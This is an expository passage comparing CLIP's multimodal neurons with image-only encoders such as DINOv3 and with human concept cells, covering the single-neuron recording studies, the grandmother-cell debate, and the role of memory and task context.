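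Such models can still become good at processing text. Fan and colleagues, in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), trained DINO models with two billion parameters on web images. A DINO model trained on data filtered to contain more text did 4.3 percent better on questions about text and charts than a CLIP model of the same size trained on the unfiltered data. But a language model answers the questions in these tests, and it could supply the connection between the letters and their meaning.

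Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, tested the image encoders on their own. They trained a classifier on photographs from 143 classes and tested whether it could classify pictures of the class names. They also trained on the pictures of names and tested on the photographs. They compared CLIP, DINO and MAE models with about one billion parameters each and similar training data.

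All three could recognise both objects and written words, but only CLIP connected them, and only in about the last tenth of its layers. Karki and colleagues also compared each photograph with the right word and with a word that differed by one letter, such as "horse" and "house". CLIP favoured the right word in its last layers, but the other two did not. Training DINO on more text-rich images helped only slightly. A DINO model with seven billion parameters did form some connection between objects and words, but it was also trained on four times as many images as the smaller DINO models, so its size may not be the only reason.

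Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, found a much stronger connection in DINOv3, a newer version. They wrote each word on 96 background pictures and compared the results with controls in which they had scrambled the letters into a texture. If f gives the encoder's vector for a picture, x_s is a background, and w and w̃_s are the word and its scrambled version, then the word's vector is

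$$\hat{\tau}_w=\frac{1}{96}\sum_{s=1}^{96}\left[f(x_s\oplus w)-f(x_s\oplus\tilde{w}_s)\right]$$

The symbol ⊕ means placing the word on the background. Subtracting the control removes most of the effect of the background and of covering part of it. The researchers then subtracted the average over all the words. They tested whether a country's capital was among the ten words closest to the country's name, and whether the correct ImageNet class was among the ten classes closest to its written name.

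| Model | Learned from captions | Capital in top 10 | Class in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B | Yes | 55.0% | 85.5% |
| DINOv3-H | No | 60.0% | 64.5% |
| DINOv3-7B | No | 60.0% | 32.5% |
| Web-DINO-1B | No | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| DINOv2-G | No | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Chance | | 0.6% | 1.0% |

An image encoder can apparently learn to link written words with things without captions. Gjølbye and colleagues found that the link in DINOv3-H was almost as strong when they used only class photographs without detectable text, so it doesn't depend on names in those photographs. DINOv3's training images came mainly from public Instagram posts, where words often appear near related objects or other words. The researchers can't say which of these taught the model what the words mean, or why the smaller DINOv3-H did better than DINOv3-7B.

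They also trained several image-only models further to match captions, using only pictures in which a program had found no text. With just four pictures per word, DINOv3-H's success at finding a written word's synonym rose from about 2 to 11 percent. The pictures had no writing for the captions to repeat, so the gain supports the idea behind inverse grounding, that training an image encoder to match language can change how it organises meaning. However, the other models hardly changed, and DINOv3-H became worse at finding capitals.

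None of these results shows that a written note would change an image-only model's answer. Gjølbye and colleagues cite work by Wang and Ma (2025) in which the meaning of words placed over pictures did not affect DINOv2's predictions. We would expect this, because DINOv2 shows no link between words and objects. DINOv3-H has such a link, so a linear probe on its features might be vulnerable to written notes, even though the model never learned from captions.

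## Concept cells in the human brain compared with CLIP's neurons

A single nerve cell in the human brain can respond both to a person's photograph and to the person's written name. Neuroscientists call these concept cells, and Goh and colleagues opened their paper with them. According to the contribution notes, Nick Cammarata drew the connection that frames the whole article. People with such a cell can read an actress's name without thinking they are looking at her, so a cell that responds to both isn't enough to cause CLIP's kind of mistake.

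### Recording from single cells

Surgeons can sometimes treat epilepsy by removing the tissue where the seizures begin. If drugs have failed and tests from outside the skull don't locate this tissue, doctors insert thin electrodes deep into the brain and monitor the patient for about a week. Fine wires at the electrode tips also pick up the electrical spikes of nearby nerve cells, so patients can take part in experiments from their beds. Doctors choose where to place the electrodes for medical reasons alone, and many go into the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is important for memory.

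For *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from eight such patients. They first showed each patient about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, some of them chosen after an interview with the patient. When a picture excited a cell, they later showed the patient three to eight different pictures of the same person or thing. Patients saw each picture six times, for one second each time, and pressed a key to indicate whether it contained a human face.

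The recordings covered 993 units, of which 343 were single cells and the rest were small groups of cells that the researchers couldn't separate. A response counted only if the unit fired at least two spikes and exceeded its normal activity by more than five standard deviations. Of these units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average they responded to only 2.8 percent of the pictures the patient saw.

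To check whether a unit responded to a person and not just to one photograph, the researchers used a measure equivalent to

$$A = P(r_+ > r_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(r_+ = r_-)$$

Here r₊ is the unit's response to a randomly chosen picture of the person, and r₋ is its response to a randomly chosen picture of anything else. A is 1 if every picture of the person excites the unit more than every other picture does, and 0.5 if the unit doesn't distinguish them. The researchers also computed each unit's A for 99 random sets of pictures. In 51 units, the real A was higher than all 99. Of these, 38 responded to a person, six to a landmark, five to an animal and two to a food. The median A was 0.94.

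### Jennifer Aniston, Halle Berry and the Sydney Opera House

One cell in the hippocampus fired in response to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. It produced about five spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and was almost silent the rest of the time. The other 80 pictures in the session, including those of her with the actor Brad Pitt, did not excite it significantly. But the set of pictures was small, and according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*.

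A cell in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and photographs of her dressed as Catwoman, one of her film roles. It didn't respond to pictures of Catwoman that weren't of Berry. It also responded to the letters "Halle Berry", which share no visual features with her face.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues tested written names in 18 of their 21 sessions, and only eight of the 132 responsive units responded to a person or thing and to its name but not to other names. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) found a higher share in a larger study, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, which recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients. Of the 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, 86 also responded to the matching written name. The proportion responding to both was 43 percent in the amygdala, 32 percent in the hippocampus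 and 12 percent in the neighbouring parahippocampal cortex.

In the 2005 study, one group of cells responded to the Sydney Opera House, the words "Sydney Opera", and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had identified both buildings as the Opera House, so the cells may have responded to what the patient believed the picture showed. However, the mistake suggests that the two buildings also look alike, and a response to their shape would explain the responses to the photographs equally well, though not the response to the words.

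### Spoken names

The 2005 study used only pictures and writing. Quian Quiroga, Kraskov, Koch and Fried added names spoken by a computer in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009). According to National Geographic's *Your brain on Oprah and Saddam*, they recorded more than 750 neurons in seven patients. One neuron responded to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her name, written or spoken. It responded more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Another neuron responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein and to his name, written or spoken.

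Five cells responded to one or more of the researchers, whom the patients had first met no more than a day or two earlier. A cell can therefore start responding to a new person within that time.

Quian Quiroga told ABC News that what matters is "the concept, not how you trigger the concept" (*Do You Have Brain Cells Devoted to Oprah?*). A later study from his group, *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* (Rey, Gori and colleagues, 2020), found that the trigger makes some difference. The researchers showed six patients three pictures of each person, along with the person's written and spoken name. They presented each picture and name 30 times instead of six so that they could compare a cell's responses statistically. The table gives the share of pairs for which the two responses differed significantly.

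| Pair that excited the same cell | Different strength | Different delay |
|---|---|---|
| Two pictures of one person | 20% | 8% |
| A picture and the written name | 35% | 44% |
| A picture and the spoken name | 37% | 55% |

Cells also took longer to respond to names than to pictures. Rey and colleagues attribute the differences to pictures and names reaching the medial temporal lobe through different parts of the cortex. Even when the same cell responds to both, its activity can carry some information about which one the person encountered.

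### How many cells respond to one concept

Rey and colleagues cite an estimate that a familiar concept excites about 0.2 percent of the neurons in the medial temporal lobe. The 2005 figures give a rough check. If 132 of 993 units each responded to 2.8 percent of the pictures, a given unit had about a 0.4 percent chance of responding to a given picture. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers had selected pictures that excited at least one unit, and many units were groups of cells.

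Another picture of the same person excites mostly the same cells, but the person's written name excites fewer of them. The estimates below are for a region of one million neurons.

| What the person sees after the first picture | Share of the first group that responds again | Number of cells |
|---|---|---|
| Another picture of the same person | about 80% | 1,600 of 2,000 |
| The person's written name | about 40% | 800 |
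| A close associate, such as Hillary Clinton after Bill Clinton | about 4% | 80 |
| An unrelated person | under 1% | fewer than 20 |

The percentages come from cells recorded a few at a time in different patients, since nobody has recorded a million human neurons at once. The overlap between two whole groups of cells is therefore estimated from the chance that a single cell responds to both things. These estimates suggest how a brain could link a face and a name to the same person while still telling them apart.

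The overlap between groups can also change quickly. In *Rapid encoding of new memories by individual neurons in the human brain* (2015), Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried taught patients to associate a person with an unrelated place. Within a few trials, many cells that had responded to only one of the two began to respond to the other as well, but not to other pictures. Rey and colleagues propose that the brain records associations through such shared cells.

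### The grandmother-cell debate

In the 1960s, the biologist Jerry Lettvin described an imaginary cell that responds only when you see or think of your grandmother. According to National Geographic, he meant it as a warning against oversimplifying how the brain stores information. A brain built this way would run out of cells, and losing one could erase your memory of your grandmother. The Polish neuroscientist Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed similar cells at about the same time and called them gnostic cells.

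The Halle Berry cell looked to many people like a grandmother cell, but its discoverers rejected this reading, partly because eight of their 51 invariant units responded to two people, or to a person and an object. They had also tested only a tiny fraction of what a patient knows, so a cell that seemed to respond to one person might have responded to others they never showed.

Their last reason was how easily they found the cells. Suppose a patient knows 10,000 people and things, and each cell responds to exactly one of them. A set of 94 pictures would then have less than a 1 percent chance of including the one that a given cell responds to, so only about three of the 343 single cells should have responded, but 64 did. The researchers favoured familiar subjects, which raises the expected number somewhat, but it would have to rise about twentyfold for the grandmother cell explanation to hold.

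The estimate of 0.2 percent leads to the same conclusion. If each of 10,000 concepts excites 0.2 percent of the cells, then each cell responds to 20 concepts on average. Martin Tovée, a neuroscientist at the University of Newcastle who had studied monkeys, told Nature News (2005) that "nobody's saying that it's a grandmother cell".

A few researchers defend the idea of grandmother cells. Bowers argued in 2009 that psychologists had dismissed them too quickly, and Quian Quiroga and Kreiman replied in *Measuring sparseness in the brain* (2010). *An extension of the localist representation theory* uses the Oprah Winfrey and Saddam Hussein cells as evidence that grandmother cells are common. Part of the dispute is about definitions. Hardly anyone believes that one cell alone stands for your grandmother and responds to nothing else. The weaker claim is only that a single cell's activity can have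 a recognisable meaning, and the Oprah cell could well qualify.

Other researchers think that even this gives single cells too much importance. In *Distributed Representation of Visual Objects by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, Valdez, Papesh and colleagues (2015) worried that showing the same pictures repeatedly might make cells look more selective, so they tested patients under more natural viewing conditions. In the hippocampus, 28 percent of neurons distinguished several objects and 18 percent only one. In the amygdala, the figures were 30 and 19 percent. According to Medical Xpress's (2015) summary of the resulting view, small responses from thousands of neurons represent what a person knows, so losing a few cells would make almost no difference.

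The two groups may partly be measuring different things. A threshold of five standard deviations picks out strong responses and ignores small ones, even if they carry information. Rey and colleagues tried to address this with a decoder, a program that guesses from a cell's spikes which picture the patient saw. The decoder didn't need a threshold. Of 35 units, only seven had spikes that let it tell apart the pictures that excited them. But the researchers had already chosen those 35 units for their strong responses, so the test reveals little about the hundreds of others. Looking only at strong responses can miss part of what a unit responds to, as with CLIP's East Africa neuron, which responded to different things at medium and high activation.

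### Cells that respond to similar faces

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus*, questioned how many of these cells respond to concepts. Across four experiments, they recorded 3,581 neurons in 19 patients. In the main experiment, 12 patients saw 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. Of the 1,577 neurons active enough to analyse, 155 responded selectively to particular people. Only 53 of these responded to a single person, and the other 102 responded to an average of about 2.5 people each.

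The researchers then tested whether the people who excited the same cell looked alike. They ran the photographs through an artificial network trained to recognise faces and used its activations to place each face on a two-dimensional map, with similar-looking faces near each other. This network had no information about who the people were or how they were connected. To find the area of the map where faces excited a cell, they compared the cell's responses with 1,000 random reshufflings. For 42 of the 102 cells, all the people who excited the cell fell within a single area, and the faces there shared features such as skin tone and eye shape.

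Cao and colleagues also had five of the patients rate how closely they associated the celebrities with one another. Of 62 cells that responded to several people, 16 followed visual similarity alone, six followed association alone, 21 followed both and 19 followed neither. The cells that responded to similar faces did not distinguish significantly between familiar and unfamiliar people.

The researchers interpret these cells as a link between the visual parts of the brain, which represent features, and cells that represent a particular person. Their results don't rule out concept cells, and the visual features of faces can't explain a response to the letters "Halle Berry". But the results show that a cell can respond to several photographs of the same person, and even to two people who know each other, for purely visual reasons. Neurons in CLIP whose labels rest mainly on photographs may also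 be responding to visual features rather than to a concept.

This is also one of the closest comparisons so far between an artificial vision network and concept cells, though the network wasn't CLIP. A direct test would show patients and RN50x4 the same photographs, drawings and written names, and check whether the cells and the units group them the same way. No one appears to have published one.

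### How OpenAI described the resemblance

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that CLIP's Spider-Man neuron bore "a remarkable resemblance" to the Halle Berry neuron, and suggested that abstraction might be a mechanism shared by artificial and natural vision. In the research paper, Goh and colleagues were more careful in places. They noted that neuroscientists had used the term "concept neurons" for cells with similar properties, but worried that the term might lead people to read too much into CLIP's units. They preferred to think of the units as the visual version of a language model's topic features.

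"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" describes some of the similarities as striking. It compares CLIP's Trump neuron to a human cell that responded to three very different pictures of Bill Clinton, and a Star Wars neuron to a cell from the 2009 study that responded to both Yoda and Luke Skywalker. The researchers found no Jennifer Aniston neuron in CLIP, but they found one for *Friends* that responds to her. This may be a closer match than it sounds, since the human Aniston cell also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow.

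Press coverage took the comparison further. Kahn wrote in Fortune that the 2005 study had found possible "grandmother" neurons, an interpretation its researchers had rejected. He also wrote that the Halle Berry cell became active when the patient heard her name, although the study had tested only written names. His article quoted Gabriel Goh and Ilya Sutskever but no neuroscientist.

### What the cells and the units have in common

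Brain cells and CLIP's units are most alike in the property that Goh and colleagues emphasised. Some of each respond to photographs, a drawing and the written name of the same subject, even though no simple visual feature connects all three. We can't say whether this is more common in the brain or in CLIP, because Goh and colleagues never reported a figure for CLIP. Estimates for the brain range from eight of 132 responsive units in 2005 to 86 of 314 selective units in the newest study.

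Concept cells and CLIP's neurons both also respond to associated people, but apparently in different ways. The strength of the Trump neuron's activation partly reflects how closely someone is associated with Trump. Rey and colleagues found that concept cells behaved more like switches. When a cell responded to two associated people, its responses differed significantly in strength in only 14 percent of pairs. In their account, the brain represents a close association by having more cells respond to both people, instead of having one cell respond more weakly to the second person. The difference isn't absolute, because the Oprah Winfrey cell responded more weakly to Whoopi Goldberg, which looks more like the Trump neuron's behavior. Two responses may also differ in strength even when the test finds no significant difference.

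In their graded responses, CLIP's neurons may have more in common with cells in the inferotemporal cortex, a visual area that sends signals to the medial temporal lobe. Rey and colleagues describe these cells as responding to complex objects in a graded way, so that a cell's response changes as an object turns or a face is gradually altered. CLIP's neurons would then combine such graded responses with the sensitivity to written names found in the medial temporal lobe, a combination that no single brain region seems to have.

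The evidence for selectivity also differs. Researchers can test a unit in CLIP on millions of images and on a whole dictionary. A session with a patient lasts about half an hour and covers around 90 pictures. The Aniston cell ignored all 80 pictures that didn't show her alone, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a cell responded to a share q of everything else the patient knew, the probability that 80 randomly chosen pictures would all fail to excite it is

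$$(1-q)^{80}$$

If q is 3.7 percent, this probability is still about 5 percent. So if the patient knew 10,000 people and things, we couldn't confidently rule out that the cell responded to as many as 370 of them. Researchers studying CLIP had far more pictures, but they mostly looked at the ones that activated a unit most strongly.

CLIP receives no sound, so spoken names have no counterpart in it. Goh and colleagues suggested that the match between CLIP's image and text encoders might be analogous to a brain cell responding to a spoken word. They considered this less interesting because CLIP's training directly rewards the match. The brain cells had no known comparable training objective, so we can learn more about the brain from a response to sound than about CLIP from a response to typed text.

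### Memory and the shortened quotation

Early on, the Distill article quoted Quian Quiroga as describing the far end of a transformation from visual shapes to "conceptual information". His original words to New Scientist were "conceptual memory-related information". He added that seeing something familiar and matching it isn't enough, and that connecting what we see with memory "brings it to life". Goh and colleagues gave the full quotation in a note and explained that they had left out the reference to memory because it was less relevant. But the cut removed what Quian Quiroga considered most important about these cells, which is also the part that fits CLIP least well.

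Niediek and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence for the role of memory. They made a short story from up to 12 pictures that had excited a patient's cells. The patient learned the story in the evening and then recalled its contents in order. In the five seconds before the matching picture appeared on the screen, while the patient was only thinking about the concept, cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more for their own preferred person or thing than for the others. Cells that responded to the story's contents also became active together during deep sleep that night, though not in the order of the story.

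CLIP's image encoder has no equivalent of recall, because its activations depend entirely on the current picture.

Concept cells and CLIP's neurons also learn differently, for the same reason. After training, a CLIP neuron's response to a given picture never changes, however often someone shows CLIP Trump next to a person it hasn't seen before. The image encoder would need further training to form a new association. Patients' cells formed new associations within a few trials. A system for remembering events would need to learn that quickly, because people can remember meeting someone at a café even if it happened only once.

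Concept cells may not be necessary for recognising what is in a picture. Quian Quiroga and colleagues point out that people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of the brain don't generally have trouble perceiving images. The cells also respond late. According to *Perceptual and contextual awareness*, they typically fire about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, and cells in the parahippocampal cortex fire 50 to 100 milliseconds earlier. This timing fits a role in storing what a person has already recognised, though it doesn't establish one. In RN50x4, by contrast, all information about the picture has to pass through the last convolutional layer before the model gives an answer, so an unusual activation there can change its output. An unusual response in a concept cell might only change what the person thinks of.

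### Why people don't mistake the name for the person

The 2005 experiment incidentally tested whether patients mistook written names for faces. The patients had to indicate whether each picture contained a human face, and the pictures included written names. They got almost every answer right. The researchers don't report errors for names separately, but the patient with the Halle Berry cell evidently had no general difficulty telling a name from a face.

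One reason may be that the brain can also use many other cells. If a written name excites only about 40 percent of the cells that a photograph excites, the remaining cells can indicate which of the two the person saw. Rey and colleagues suggest that these differences may help people remember whether they saw, heard or read about something. They also argue that the visual cortex keeps the sensory details that concept cells discard. A person reading "Halle Berry" therefore has information about both the letters and the actress.

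But CLIP has information that distinguishes writing from objects too, since later experiments found partly separate routes for the two in vision transformers. A unit that responds to both a spider and the word "spider" doesn't prevent the rest of the network from distinguishing them. The human case therefore suggests looking at how each system uses this information when it has to give an answer.

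People can use the question to decide what to pay attention to. For example, a note on an apple is irrelevant when someone asks what fruit is on the table. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations between concepts*, found that concept cells are also sensitive to the task. They studied 61 such cells while 12 patients compared pictures. After a delay, 33 of the cells responded to pictures that didn't normally excite them, but only when the patient had to compare the picture with the cell's preferred concept. The cells fired more when the patient paid attention to that concept.

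CLIP's image encoder can't adjust in this way because it never receives the question. A person with the same limitation would have to describe a labelled apple in one word without knowing whether the questioner was asking about the fruit or the writing.

Extra time may also help people resist the written word. In the Stroop test, they usually name the ink colour correctly, but they take longer and sometimes make mistakes. CLIP can't slow down, and it made errors at a very high rate. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of time from the effect of knowing the task, since people taking a Stroop test have also been told to ignore the word.
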